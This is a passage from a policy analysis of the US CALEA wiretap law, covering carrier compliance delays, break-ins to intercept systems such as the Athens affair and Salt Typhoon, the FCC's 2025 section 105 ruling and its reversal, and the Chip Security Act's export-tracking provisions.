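Carriers that had done the work were probably more willing to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to the country as a whole. It is better evidence of why some switches still fell short. The government had spent heavily on software licenses, but of the respondents' 1,530 switches that could not deliver a proper intercept, 1,210 had active software and nobody trained to operate it.

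### Did the delay do much harm?

The auditors thought the slow progress on landline switches had probably done limited damage, mainly because suspects had moved to mobile phones. Of the wiretaps that judges authorized in 2004, 88 percent were for portable devices, 5 percent for homes and 2 percent for businesses. The FBI estimated that a much larger share of mobile switches than landline switches had working CALEA software.

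Demand for the new features on landlines was also low. Four landline carriers in areas with a lot of surveillance said that less than 1 percent to 6.25 percent of their intercept orders from 2002 to 2004 had required CALEA features. The rest needed only an ordinary tap.

Failures blamed on carriers were also hard to find. The auditors sent questionnaires to 1,396 law enforcement offices and received 723 replies. Of the 641 offices that had done no electronic surveillance in 2004, 526 said they had not needed it and 146 said they could not afford it. Only eight said a carrier had been unable to carry out surveillance. The FBI's file of 57 case examples described 23 unsuccessful intercepts, none on a landline. Sixteen involved push-to-talk on mobile phones.

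The FBI told the auditors that state and local police had reported serious problems at its technical forum. The auditors read the minutes and found no significant mention of such problems. FBI staff said that people had made comments about them but nobody had written the comments down.

This is fairly good evidence that not many landline investigations collapsed, but weaker evidence that the delay was harmless. Nobody recorded the taps that police decided not to attempt, and officers gave carriers' noncompliance as one reason for not asking for CALEA features, so low demand was partly a result of the delay. The 88 percent figure also covers only wiretaps that capture conversations in criminal cases. It leaves out intelligence cases and pen registers, where the landline share may have been higher.

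Police who could use the features valued them. Before CALEA, an officer and a telephone company employee often had to be at the switch, and intercept data could take several weeks to arrive. With the software active, the carrier could set up a tap from one central office, often within a day. Taps on landlines without the software remained slower.

### The 2007 deadline for broadband

The FCC handled the deadline for broadband and internet calling more strictly. The United States Telecom Association asked it to count the 18-month compliance period from May 2006, when the FCC settled several open questions about how the rules would work. That would have moved the deadline to about November 2007. The FCC refused and kept the May 14, 2007 deadline for everyone.

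Most of these companies could not get extensions, because they had installed their equipment after October 1998. They could still ask the FCC to rule that compliance was not reasonably achievable, but filing such a petition did not postpone the deadline. Once again, carriers faced a fixed deadline while the industry's standards groups were still working on the specifications.

The Justice Department had asked the FCC for a series of benchmarks that companies would have to meet on the way to compliance. The FCC declined, but required each covered company to file a short form, later known as Form 445. Companies had to report whether each service already complied, what method they would use, what problems they had met and when they expected to finish. The FCC kept the forms from the public but shared them with the FBI, which used them to decide whose systems to test first.

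Between 2005 and 2007, FBI engineers tested intercept systems at 12 providers of newer services, and the tests showed how much a company's own report could miss. The 2008 audit analyzed 50 faults from four of the tests. Of these, 26 would have given police incomplete data, eight inaccurate data and another eight unusable data. One system failed to capture all of a suspect's communications. Another could not begin a tap until the suspect's modem and computer were switched on.

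The FBI and the companies then worked on repairs, but the companies did not have to take part. The FBI could test only willing companies, which were probably not the least compliant. Its annual surveys of investigators suggest that problems continued. The share who said that a provider's noncompliance had hindered an investigation rose from 22 percent in 2005 to 41 percent in 2006. This increase came before the new deadline and may partly reflect more attempts at difficult taps, since the share who had tried to intercept internet calls rose from 8 to 34 percent.

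### Signs that a mandate is stalling

The first warning that a deadline may be missed can come from comparing the time left with the time suppliers need once the specification is settled. When the J-Standard appeared, the time left was already much too short, so anyone making this comparison could have predicted the first postponement.

An extension is a bad sign only when a company gets it just by asking, or when its second request looks like the first. A request that lists completed work and dates for the rest gives the regulator something to check two years later.

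Official figures deserve suspicion when they stay the same from one report to the next, as the FBI's estimate of 10 to 20 percent did, or when they measure something other than a working feature. Money spent, licenses bought and fewer extension requests all looked like progress under CALEA, but none showed that a carrier's technician could start a tap. The best evidence came from asking about each stage separately and from testing finished systems.

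A lack of lawsuits or complaints could mean that everyone has complied, or that the intended users have stopped trying to use the feature. Asking those users is the way to find out. Under CALEA, some police had stopped applying for wiretap orders they didn't expect the carrier to be able to carry out, so those failures never reached a judge.

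## Keeping intruders out of intercept systems

CALEA requires carriers to be able to tap a customer without the customer noticing. Anyone who breaks into a carrier's intercept equipment can also tap customers unnoticed, and may learn whom the government is watching. Intruders in Greece used a mobile company's intercept software to listen to the prime minister, and hackers linked to the Chinese state reached American carriers' intercept systems in a campaign that became public in 2024. Security researchers had warned of such attacks for years, but it is hard to show that the mandate caused them.

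### What an intruder can gain

An intercept system copies the communications of selected customers and keeps a list of those customers. An eavesdropper inside a carrier's switch doesn't have to go near the target or tamper with their phone. Encrypting the radio link between phone and tower doesn't prevent this, because an ordinary call crosses the middle of the carrier's network unencrypted.

A foreign intelligence service may learn more from the record of who is under surveillance than from the calls. If the FBI is tapping a man who passes documents to the service, and the service finds his number on a carrier's wiretap list, it can warn him and cut its ties. It can also guess that the FBI hasn't noticed his colleague, whose number isn't on the list. A witness from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, told a congressional committee in *Communications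 Networks Safety and Security* that such a list showed China which of its agents the United States had detected. Susan Landau, a cybersecurity professor at Tufts University, wrote in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (2024) that losing the wiretap orders would be roughly as bad as putting Kim Philby, the Soviet spy inside British intelligence, in charge of the FBI's Russia counterintelligence office.

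### The tapping of officials in Greece

On March 10, 2005, the head of Vodafone Greece told the prime minister's office that someone had been tapping the phones of about 100 of its mobile customers. The targets included Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, several ministers, the mayor of Athens, an employee of the American embassy, and some peace activists. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007) from parliamentary testimony and technical records.

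Vodafone had not bought the intercept feature that the intruders abused, but part of it was installed on the company's switches. Ericsson, which made the switches, supplied the feature in two pieces. One piece of software copied a customer's calls and sent the copy to the police. The other, an optional purchase, let the carrier's staff enter court orders and manage the taps. In early 2003 a routine upgrade put the copying software on Vodafone's switches, as a letter from Ericsson noted at the time. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006), a carrier would have had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords to activate the feature. Vodafone therefore had no proper way to make lawful taps with the copying software, though intruders could still abuse it.

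In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, the intruders added their own software to three of the switches. It started taps directly, sent a second copy of each call to one of a set of other mobile phones, and hid itself from Vodafone's technicians. Prevelakis and Spinellis think the missing management software helped the intruders avoid detection. A carrier with both the interception and management software has a list of authorized taps and a list of running taps, so an auditor can look for taps that appear only on the second list. Vodafone had no list of authorized taps. Even a full audit might have failed, though, because the intruders stored the tapped numbers in a hidden part of the switch's memory and not in its official register.

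The intruders accidentally revealed themselves on January 24, 2005, when they updated their software and disrupted the delivery of text messages. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault, and on March 4 Ericsson reported unauthorized software on the network. Four days later, Vodafone's chief executive ordered technicians to remove it, before investigators could trace the phones that had been receiving the intercepted calls.

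Vodafone then lost much of the remaining evidence. In July it upgraded two servers and wiped their access logs without keeping backups. It also destroyed visitor records for one of the buildings. The switches had kept activity logs for only five days because the company needed the storage for billing data. In December 2006 the Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. Nobody has established who the intruders were or whether anyone inside the company helped them.

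In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis reported that Matt Blaze, who had found a flaw in the Clipper chip, saw the Vodafone case as evidence that intercept interfaces become attractive targets. Steven Bellovin, another computer security researcher, agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure, both of which Spinellis had found badly lacking there.

The link to CALEA is indirect. Landau writes that Ericsson's interface followed European specifications modeled on CALEA's requirements. The Greek decree on lawful interception procedures took effect on March 10, 2005, two years after the upgrade. So the code probably reached Athens because Ericsson sold similar software in many countries, some of which required the feature.

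### Weaknesses in the designs

The Greek intruders bypassed the intended controls. Researchers who studied intercept designs found that some of the controls were weak or missing.

In *Can They Hear Me Now?*, Sherr, Shah and colleagues (2009) examined the standard interface through which American switches deliver intercepted calls to the police. They found that a person under surveillance could overload the link to the police, causing investigators to lose call records and even the calls themselves. This weakness helps a suspect escape a tap but doesn't let an outsider start one.

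Another gap in these standards matters more for intruders. According to Landau, a revised version of the J-Standard did not require any check on the identity of whoever connected to the channels carrying intercepted calls and call data, though carriers could add one themselves. Bates, Butler and colleagues, in *Accountable Wiretapping*, found that engineers often designed CALEA systems on the assumption that operators were trustworthy and that targets would not try to evade the tap. They proposed keeping records that would reveal any later tampering, which would have been useful in Athens.

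Tom Cross, who managed a security research team at IBM, studied the intercept interface in Cisco's internet routers. OpenNet Initiative's *How Legal Wiretaps Could Let Hackers In* (2010) reports that he found weaknesses that could let hackers carry out illegal wiretaps. He chose Cisco because it was the only company that had published its design, and he thought other companies' systems probably had similar problems. In the summary of his Black Hat talk, *Exploiting Lawful Intercept to Wiretap the Internet* (2010), he noted that most intercept technology is proprietary and difficult for outsiders to review. Publishing its design therefore exposed Cisco to criticism that its competitors avoided, though their customers were not necessarily safer.

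The NSA tested some switches because the Defense Department could not use them otherwise. In 2011 Dickie George, the agency's former technical director for information assurance, told Landau that it had found security problems in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested. This is Landau's account of a conversation, and George did not say how serious the problems were. But the switches came from several large manufacturers, so the problems were probably common. The same year, Landau asked the FCC whether its oversight of CALEA included analyzing how an attacker might misuse the switches, and the staff replied that they had never thought about it.

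This research shows that experts easily found flaws wherever they were able to look, and that nobody had a duty to check for them. None of it describes a real break-in at an American carrier.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that the U.S. government links to the Chinese state. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2024 that the group had broken into American telecommunications companies and might have reached the systems those companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Federal agencies had been investigating since the late spring. On November 13, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed part of the Journal's report in a joint statement.

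The most detailed official account of the intercept systems came from a senior FBI official who briefed reporters anonymously in December. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), the official said that wiretap systems were one of several targets. Forensic work at two of the companies showed that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before they moved to the CALEA system and the devices around it. The official added that the hackers did not necessarily enter through the CALEA system "in all cases," so they may sometimes have done so.

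Many later accounts mix these statements with press reports, although the evidence behind them differs a good deal.

| What the hackers did | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Stole customers' call records from several companies | FBI and CISA, joint statement |
| Reached the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government or politics | FBI and CISA, joint statement |
| Copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests | FBI and CISA, joint statement |
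| Entered carriers' CALEA systems | Unnamed senior FBI official |
| May have held access to the intercept infrastructure for months or longer | Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources |
| Reached such systems at Verizon, AT&T and Lumen in particular | Press reports |
| Obtained orders from foreign intelligence investigations | Not confirmed; the FBI official said only that CALEA systems handle some of them |

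Officials confirmed that the hackers copied information about court-ordered surveillance, but the joint statement did not specify whether this was a full list of targets, some of the orders or some of the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (January 2025) still stated only that public reporting suggested the hackers had targeted intercept systems. It noted that the government had not disclosed the hackers' methods or the specific systems they had targeted.

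Press reports have also linked the intercept systems to the tapping of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. The joint statement confirmed that the hackers reached some political figures' communications, but neither it nor the FBI official's account of the intercept systems explained how. The hackers may have used the carriers' wiretap functions or some other control over the network.

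In 2025 officials gave more detail about the hacking beyond the intercept systems. Cynthia Kaiser, of the FBI's cyber division, said at a February conference that the collection of call records had been "gigantic and seemingly indiscriminate," according to CyberScoop (2025). An FBI advisory that September reported victims in more than 80 countries, and ITPro reported that the group had also broken into state National Guard networks. Meanwhile the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks, and then withdrew the ruling.

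Most of the new information in 2026 was about the carriers' general security. In August, staff of the House Select Committee on China published *Stranger Pings*, a report on three Chinese state-owned telephone companies that still had equipment in American data centers. Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) reports that China Mobile International's network had appeared at least 192 times in internet routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. The committee acknowledged that this did not definitively link the company to the hacks, and the finding doesn't show how anyone reached a wiretap system.

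In November, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that the government had received a warning four years earlier that weak security in national telecommunications networks had created a "perilous" situation. The warning came in a cyber agency's report that the government withheld, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

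### The FBI's own surveillance records

Police also hold surveillance data after a carrier delivers it. On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on an unclassified system that stores data from pen registers and trap and trace devices. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the case, that the Justice Department told Congress the intruders had exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance. According to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), the system also contained personal information about the subjects of investigations.

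The FBI confirmed that the intruders gained access through a third party, which it did not name. It classed the breach as a "major incident," the legal category that requires an agency to notify Congress. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese connection, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm one.

Two other FBI breaches that year did not involve intercept systems. In September, hackers stole data about FBI employees, including analysts who worked on electronic surveillance, according to *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In November, President Trump acknowledged a hack of the database that police nationwide use to track wanted people, missing persons and stolen property.

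CALEA did not create the FBI's store of pen register data, which the FBI would need under any law that let it use pen registers, however carriers collected the data. The February breach is still relevant to CALEA because it exposed the same kind of secret that Salt Typhoon had sought from carriers. Even perfect security at every carrier would not have protected the exposed phone numbers once the FBI had them.

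### Did the mandate cause the break-ins?

Landau wrote in November 2024 that the Salt Typhoon breach "almost certainly occurred as a result of" CALEA. EPIC later stated that the hackers succeeded by exploiting the system carriers had to create for lawful interception. EFF wrote more cautiously that hackers had "apparently compromised" the path companies had set up for law enforcement.

If these critics mean that CALEA let the hackers in, the public evidence is mostly against them. At the two companies the FBI official described, the hackers were already in the network when they reached the CALEA system. Landau's article appeared about three weeks before that briefing and could not have considered it, but EPIC wrote after it. The security advice that American and allied agencies published in December 2024 addressed ordinary weaknesses. It urged companies to use stronger passwords on Cisco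 equipment, turn off an insecure remote-control feature, manage devices over a separate network and keep better logs. An intercept system holds data on the people under surveillance, so it is an unlikely source for the huge collection of call records that Kaiser described.

However, two companies are a small sample of the roughly 80 that the hackers had entered by December 2024. Landau suggested that the hackers might have started with one of the outside firms that handle intercepts for smaller carriers, since several companies seemed to have been breached at once. No official has confirmed this. If it were true, CALEA would be more to blame, because those firms exist largely to help carriers comply with the law.

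CALEA is easier to blame for giving the hackers something valuable to take once they were inside, though that risk existed before the law. Telephone companies kept databases of their taps in the 1980s, and Landau recounts that the hacker Kevin Poulsen got into those of Pacific Bell, the California telephone company. In 2013 the Washington Post reported that Chinese hackers who had broken into Google several years earlier had reached a database of American surveillance targets. CALEA did not cover Google's e-mail service, but Google still had to keep track of its court orders, and any company that helps with surveillance will have a list of targets.

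CALEA probably made the list easier to steal, although Landau stresses that nobody has published the technical details needed to be sure. In the 1980s, a few telephone company offices in each city kept their own records of local taps. Carriers now store intercept orders more centrally, so one break-in can expose more of them. They can also send intercepted calls to the police over the internet, which is harder to secure than the leased lines they used before. CALEA still requires an employee to activate each tap, but the employee does it through software, so a hacker with the employee's password could do it too.

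Skilled intruders who control a switch might be able to copy calls even if the manufacturer had never installed an intercept function. The Greek intruders wrote the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code, so they clearly had the expertise to alter a switch. But they used Ericsson's function to copy the calls, and without it they would have had to build and hide their own copying function too. A built-in function saves intruders work, especially if they are less skilled than the ones in Athens.

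T-Mobile's experience suggests that ordinary security made a large difference. T-Mobile has the same duties under CALEA as AT&T and Verizon, and the same group attacked all three. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the company largely avoided a widespread breach because it detected the hackers early. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its cybersecurity chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable to a compromised system. This is only one company, and the hackers may have tried harder elsewhere, but T-Mobile should have done no better than its competitors if the mandate alone had decided the outcome.

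### What better protection could and could not fix

Better security would have prevented some of this harm even with the mandate in place. Missing logs helped the 2024 hackers, and Vodafone helped the Greek ones by discarding its logs after five days. A standard that required an identity check would have closed one obvious gap in American intercept systems. Landau recommends separating the intercept controls from other software and requiring a physical device to log in and two people to approve access. She also wants experts to try to break into the systems before carriers use them and regularly afterwards.

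Other risks remain however well a carrier protects the feature. The software has to copy calls without the customer noticing, so customers can't report misuse. It also runs on equipment that serves all customers, most of whom will never be wiretapped. Blaze told a House committee in April 2025 that "something like Salt Typhoon was inevitable," according to The Washington Times (2025). "Inevitable" is too strong, given what happened at T-Mobile, but every additional function gives attackers more to target.

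The mandate also weakens the incentive to protect the feature. When the FCC was extending CALEA to internet telephony, Bellovin, Blaze and Landau argued that companies would not pay for very secure wiretap software because they did not need it to run their business. A telephone company notices quickly if its billing software fails, and customers complain if their calls don't connect. If its wiretap software has a hole, the people most likely to find it are criminals and foreign spies, who have reason to keep quiet. A law can counter the weak incentive by requiring tests, as Landau and Blaze both propose, but somebody has to pay for them, and CALEA provided no money for testing.

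In testimony quoted on the blog of security engineer Alec Muffett, Blaze also proposed requiring carriers to keep intercept functions switched off by default, including in facilities where no wiretaps are active. This would reduce the risk from an intruder who steals an employee's password but can't change the switch's software. It would have done little in Athens, where intruders used the intercept feature even though Vodafone had never activated it.

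That case also casts doubt on the safety of unused intercept software in the United States. The FBI's licenses helped put the software on many landline switches where carriers left it inactive for years, so those switches carried some of the risk without helping the police. Removing the software until a carrier needs it would protect switches better than turning it off. But after a judge approved a tap, the police would have to wait for the carrier to install and test the software, and CALEA requires carriers to be able to isolate a suspect's calls "expeditiously."

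## Assigning responsibility for security: the FCC's ruling and its reversal

CALEA's security provision, section 105, is one sentence long. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that it requires carriers to keep intruders out of their networks. In November, with a new chairman and a different majority, the agency rejected that reading and withdrew both the ruling and the cybersecurity rules it had proposed alongside it.

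### What section 105 covers

The U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* makes a carrier responsible for wiretaps and the collection of call-identifying information "within its switching premises." The carrier must make sure that nobody can have either one "activated" without a court order or other lawful authorization. Activation also requires the intervention of an officer or employee of the carrier, acting under FCC regulations.

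A detective without a warrant who wants to listen to a shop's calls has to go through a technician at the telephone company, who is supposed to ask for the court order. The technician can't lawfully tap the shop out of curiosity, because that takes a court order too.

Section 105 is poorly suited to break-ins over the internet. It does not mention outsiders, passwords, logs or testing, and it does not require carriers to report break-ins. It also probably does not protect a carrier's list of people under surveillance, because the word "activated" suits a tap better than a file.

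Congress left the details to the FCC. Section 229 of the Communications Act, the FCC's main statute, requires the agency to make carriers set policies for authorizing taps, prevent unauthorized ones and keep secure records of both kinds. The FCC's rules concentrated on staff. *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control* (2021) requires a carrier to appoint a senior officer responsible for meeting section 105 and to require that employees have both legal authority and the company's approval for a tap.

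### The ruling of January 2025

The FCC had already extended section 105 beyond carriers' staff in 2019, when it was restricting equipment from suppliers it did not trust. It reasoned that a supplier might keep a hidden ability to start wiretaps, and that carriers "appear to have a duty to avoid such risks."

On December 5, 2024, with the Salt Typhoon break-ins in the news, the FCC announced that its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, had proposed a ruling on how carriers manage their networks as well as what they buy. The commissioners adopted it on January 15, 2025, over two dissents, and released it the next day. The reasoning appears in the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), and it has four main steps:

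1. A carrier "shall ensure" that interceptions happen "only" with lawful authority and an employee's help. It must therefore prevent interception by any other means.
2. The sentence covers "any interception," and federal wiretap law defines the term broadly, without regard to who is listening. It therefore covers hackers as well as police.
3. Earlier versions of the bill applied the duty only to a "court ordered or lawfully authorized interception." Congress dropped those words, which suggests that it wanted to cover unlawful interceptions too.
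4. An intruder can enter through an office computer or a supplier and move from there to the switch. A carrier therefore can't protect its switches without basic security throughout the company.

The third step is weaker than it looks because the final text also requires a court order or other lawful authority before a tap can start. That requirement made the dropped words redundant, so whoever edited the bill may have cut them only to tidy it. The change does show that section 105 covers unlawful taps, but not that Congress was thinking of foreign hackers.

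The FCC gave examples of what it expected, including strong passwords, multifactor authentication and limits on which employees can reach which systems. A carrier that failed to fix known vulnerabilities would probably also fall short. But the FCC also wrote that carriers must prevent "all incidents" of unauthorized interception. Lide, of the law firm Keller and Heckman, took that literally in *FCC Responds to Cybersecurity Threats with CALEA Ruling*, telling clients that every such incident would be a violation. On that view, a carrier that took every sensible precaution and was still breached by a foreign intelligence service would have broken the law.

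### The annual certification

The ruling took effect immediately. The rules proposed with it would have needed public comment and another vote, and would have covered many more companies, including radio and television stations, satellite operators and 911 providers.

Each company would have had to write a plan identifying the risks it faced, the controls it used against them and how it made sure those controls worked. Its chief executive or another senior officer would have signed the plan. The company could have based the plan on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework, which many carriers say they already follow. Once a year it would have certified to the FCC that it had created, updated and implemented the plan, and the FCC could have asked to see the plan.

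The certification would have required a senior officer to attest to the company's security, which section 105 does not. It would have been weak evidence that a network was secure, since companies would have been vouching for themselves. The FCC asked whether it should also require regular audits, and whether outsiders should carry them out, but it proposed neither requirement.

### The reversal

In February 2025, three trade associations representing mobile, cable and telephone companies asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. Roy Neel had led the telephone group, USTelecom, in the 1990s. EPIC opposed the request and, according to Communications Daily's *Major Trade Associations Urge FCC to Overturn Salt Typhoon Ruling* (2025), complained that the carriers "on whose watch" the breach had happened were now obstructing the remedy. The associations replied that EPIC had not answered their argument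 about CALEA's text.

On November 20, 2025, the FCC (2025) voted two to one to rescind the ruling and the proposed rules. Brendan Carr, who had dissented in January and had since become chairman, voted with Olivia Trusty for the reversal, and Anna Gomez dissented.

| Question about section 105 | FCC, January 2025 | FCC, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover hackers as well as police? | Yes, because it covers "any interception" | No direct answer; what they take matters more than who takes it |
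| Where does the duty apply? | Throughout the company | Within the switching premises |
| What does it protect? | Communications and call-identifying information, against all unauthorized interception and access | Communications in transit, not stored data, and a narrow class of call data |
| Does it bind carriers without new rules? | Yes, immediately | The FCC can enforce only its own rules; enforcing the Act itself appears to be for the courts |

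The majority's strongest argument is about location. Congress wrote "within its switching premises," and the January ruling gave those words almost no effect. The FCC had pointed out in that ruling that the phrase includes routers and switches that run in software, so it means more than an exchange building, but it can hardly mean every computer a carrier owns.

The majority quoted the January argument about intruders moving through a network but did not answer it. The facts support that argument, since at two companies the hackers reached the CALEA system from elsewhere in the network. A reading between the two rulings was possible, in which a carrier would have to stop unauthorized taps at the switch and secure another system only where an intruder could use it to start one.

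To decide what section 105 protects, the majority relied on court decisions that limit "interception" to acquiring a message while it is traveling. It cited the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and noted that one decision elsewhere had doubted this limit. This reading would leave out stored messages. It does not settle whether section 105 protects call records, which the hackers took in enormous numbers, because the section covers "access to call-identifying information" separately from interception. The majority replied, correctly, that the definition of that information is too narrow to make carriers secure all their data, but call records are only part of that data.

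The enforcement argument is sound but limited. When the FCC decided in 2006 that it could enforce CALEA itself, it wrote the four capabilities into its own rules. American Action Forum's *FCC May Be Overstepping on Cybersecurity* likewise described the January ruling as an interpretation of existing law, not a binding rule. But the lack of rules was a reason to write some, and the majority instead withdrew the proposal that would have started that process. The FCC had never published the proposal in the Federal Register, so nobody had commented on it.

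The FCC withdrew the ruling before any court had decided whether it was right. Because the Supreme Court had overruled <em>Chevron</em>, a court would not have had to defer to either of the FCC's readings of CALEA.

### Voluntary measures and the dissent

Apart from its argument about the text, the majority also called the January ruling vague and inflexible, and said it gave carriers no guidance about which weaknesses to fix first. The trade associations welcomed the vote in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) and called the withdrawn requirements "prescriptive." Vagueness is the fairer complaint, since the ruling gave examples of good practice without specifying how much would be enough.

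In place of the ruling, the majority relied on carriers' cooperation. Carriers had agreed to install security updates faster, review who could reach which systems, cut unnecessary outbound connections and search harder for intruders. Leading companies were also setting up a new center to share information about threats. Most of the detail came from a letter the three associations had sent the FCC five weeks earlier, which described steps that "some" carriers had taken. The order gives no figures and cites no outside check of the results.

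Carr (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, added that no intelligence official had encouraged him to support the January ruling, and that officials, whom he did not name, had told him it would discourage cooperation. The concern is plausible, because a company that fears a penalty may be slower to admit a breach, but the same concern could apply to almost any security rule.

The majority also said that the ruling did not respond to the nature of the threat, but its own account of the attacks makes that hard to accept. The majority wrote in the Federal Register version, the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), that the hackers had used publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses. The January ruling had asked for fixes to known vulnerabilities, among other measures.

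In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) called the new approach "governing by hope rather than by duty." The majority had listed security requirements that carriers already faced under securities law, state law and other FCC rules. Gomez answered that the list showed both that the FCC accepted the need for some requirements and that the existing ones had not stopped Salt Typhoon. She had proposed a bipartisan rulemaking to clarify the January requirements, but her colleagues had declined. If the majority's main objections were to vagueness and haste, that proposal would have addressed them.

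In her shorter legal argument, Gomez quoted section 105, concluded that it places a cybersecurity duty on carriers, and said that the Communications Act lets the FCC implement it. She did not address the limit to switching premises or the distinction between traveling and stored data. She cited the FCC's requirements for reporting data breaches, which the Sixth Circuit had recently upheld, as an example of a rule that opponents had wrongly called unlawful. That court has since agreed to rehear the case with all its judges, according to Law360's *FCC Data Breach Reg Can't End-Run Congress, 6th Circ. Told*.

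### Bills and rules since the reversal

In December 2024, before the FCC ruled, Senator Ron Wyden published a draft bill that would order the agency to write security rules for carriers. His office's *Wyden Releases Draft Legislation to Secure U.S. Phone Networks* (2024) blamed the FCC for never fully implementing the 1994 requirement. An order from Congress would be a more direct remedy than the FCC's own ruling, and it would answer the objection that the agency lacked authority, whatever section 105 means.

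The main bill to follow the reversal, the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act, relies on voluntary measures. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced it on September 24, 2026. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports that it would set up a working group of carriers, suppliers and security experts in the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The group would write best practices (Starks 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*), which companies could choose whether to follow. Companies could also seek a certificate, which *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta 2026) describes as independent. An independent certificate would be better evidence of security than the self-certification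 the FCC proposed in 2025, but a carrier with poor security could choose not to apply.

Meanwhile, in June 2026 the FCC required participants in the national emergency alert systems to use strong passwords, install security updates promptly and protect their equipment with firewalls, according to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026). A mobile company that sends emergency alerts must now take these precautions for its alert equipment, while the FCC's section 105 rules still deal mainly with which employees may start a wiretap.

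### What the 1994 drafters left open

Congress described the access it wanted in detail, including how many taps a carrier must handle at once, and provided for an industry standard to settle the rest. Section 105 has no such standard and does not specify whether a carrier must prevent every break-in or only take reasonable precautions. So in 2025 the commissioners argued over "any," "interception" and "switching premises," words that Congress had probably chosen with police and telephone company staff in mind. The danger from outsiders was already known, since the industry coalition had warned in 1992 that criminals might exploit built-in access.

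The Act contains one other protection, the fourth capability in section 103, which requires carriers to carry out taps in a way that protects other customers' communications and information about the tap itself. That wording fits the theft of a list of wiretap targets better than section 105 does, and it is already part of the FCC's rules. Neither side based its case on this provision. Because it concerns how carriers help with lawful taps, it would probably not cover the mass theft of call records, but it might have supported a narrower ruling about intercept systems.

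Congress could have avoided much of the dispute by requiring carriers to keep everyone without lawful authority, including outsiders, from using the intercept system or reading its records. It would not have needed to list security measures, which would have gone out of date. It could have let industry write a standard that anyone could challenge before the FCC, as section 107 already provided for the wiretaps themselves.

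## The Chip Security Act set against CALEA's choices

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department one year to decide how exporters must show that nobody has diverted their AI chips to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defense act. The bill's drafters faced nearly all the choices that Congress faced when it passed CALEA in 1994, but they made some of them differently and changed their minds about several.

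### The bill as introduced

The *Chip Security Act*, as Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the U.S. House in May 2025, is only a few pages long and covers the most advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. It would have given Commerce 180 days after enactment to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every such product before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country.

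Suppose an American company has a license to ship servers with AI chips to a cloud company in Malaysia. Under this text, the servers would have needed a working location check before they left. If the exporter later got credible information that the servers were at another address, were being used by somebody else or had been tampered with, it would have had to promptly tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls. Commerce could also have checked the servers' location itself and kept a record of where every exported chip was and who was using it.

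A further stage could have gone well beyond tracking. Commerce would have had a year to study additional features, including ways to verify what work a chip was doing and to change how an illicitly acquired chip functioned, and then two more years to require any of them it found appropriate. This could have led to the block on unlicensed chips that Bill Foster, the bill's Democratic co-lead, wanted.

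### How the drafting changed

A marked-up July 15 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) shows how much the text had changed in two months. In August, Huizenga's office had another version drafted for that year's defense bill as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). After the committee's vote, Huizenga offered a revised text for the next defense bill as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28. Rehman quotes the main passages of the committee's version.

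| | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft, July 2025 | Committee, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What a mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Verify the chip's location | Verify whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | Same as committee |
| Methods that qualify | Not listed | On-site audits, company certifications, signal timing, others | On-site audits, signal timing, others | On-site audits, company attestations, signal timing, others |
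| Study of enhanced mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years | Due in two years | Due in two years |
| Requiring enhanced mechanisms | Commerce "shall" | Commerce "shall" | Commerce "may" | Commerce "may" |
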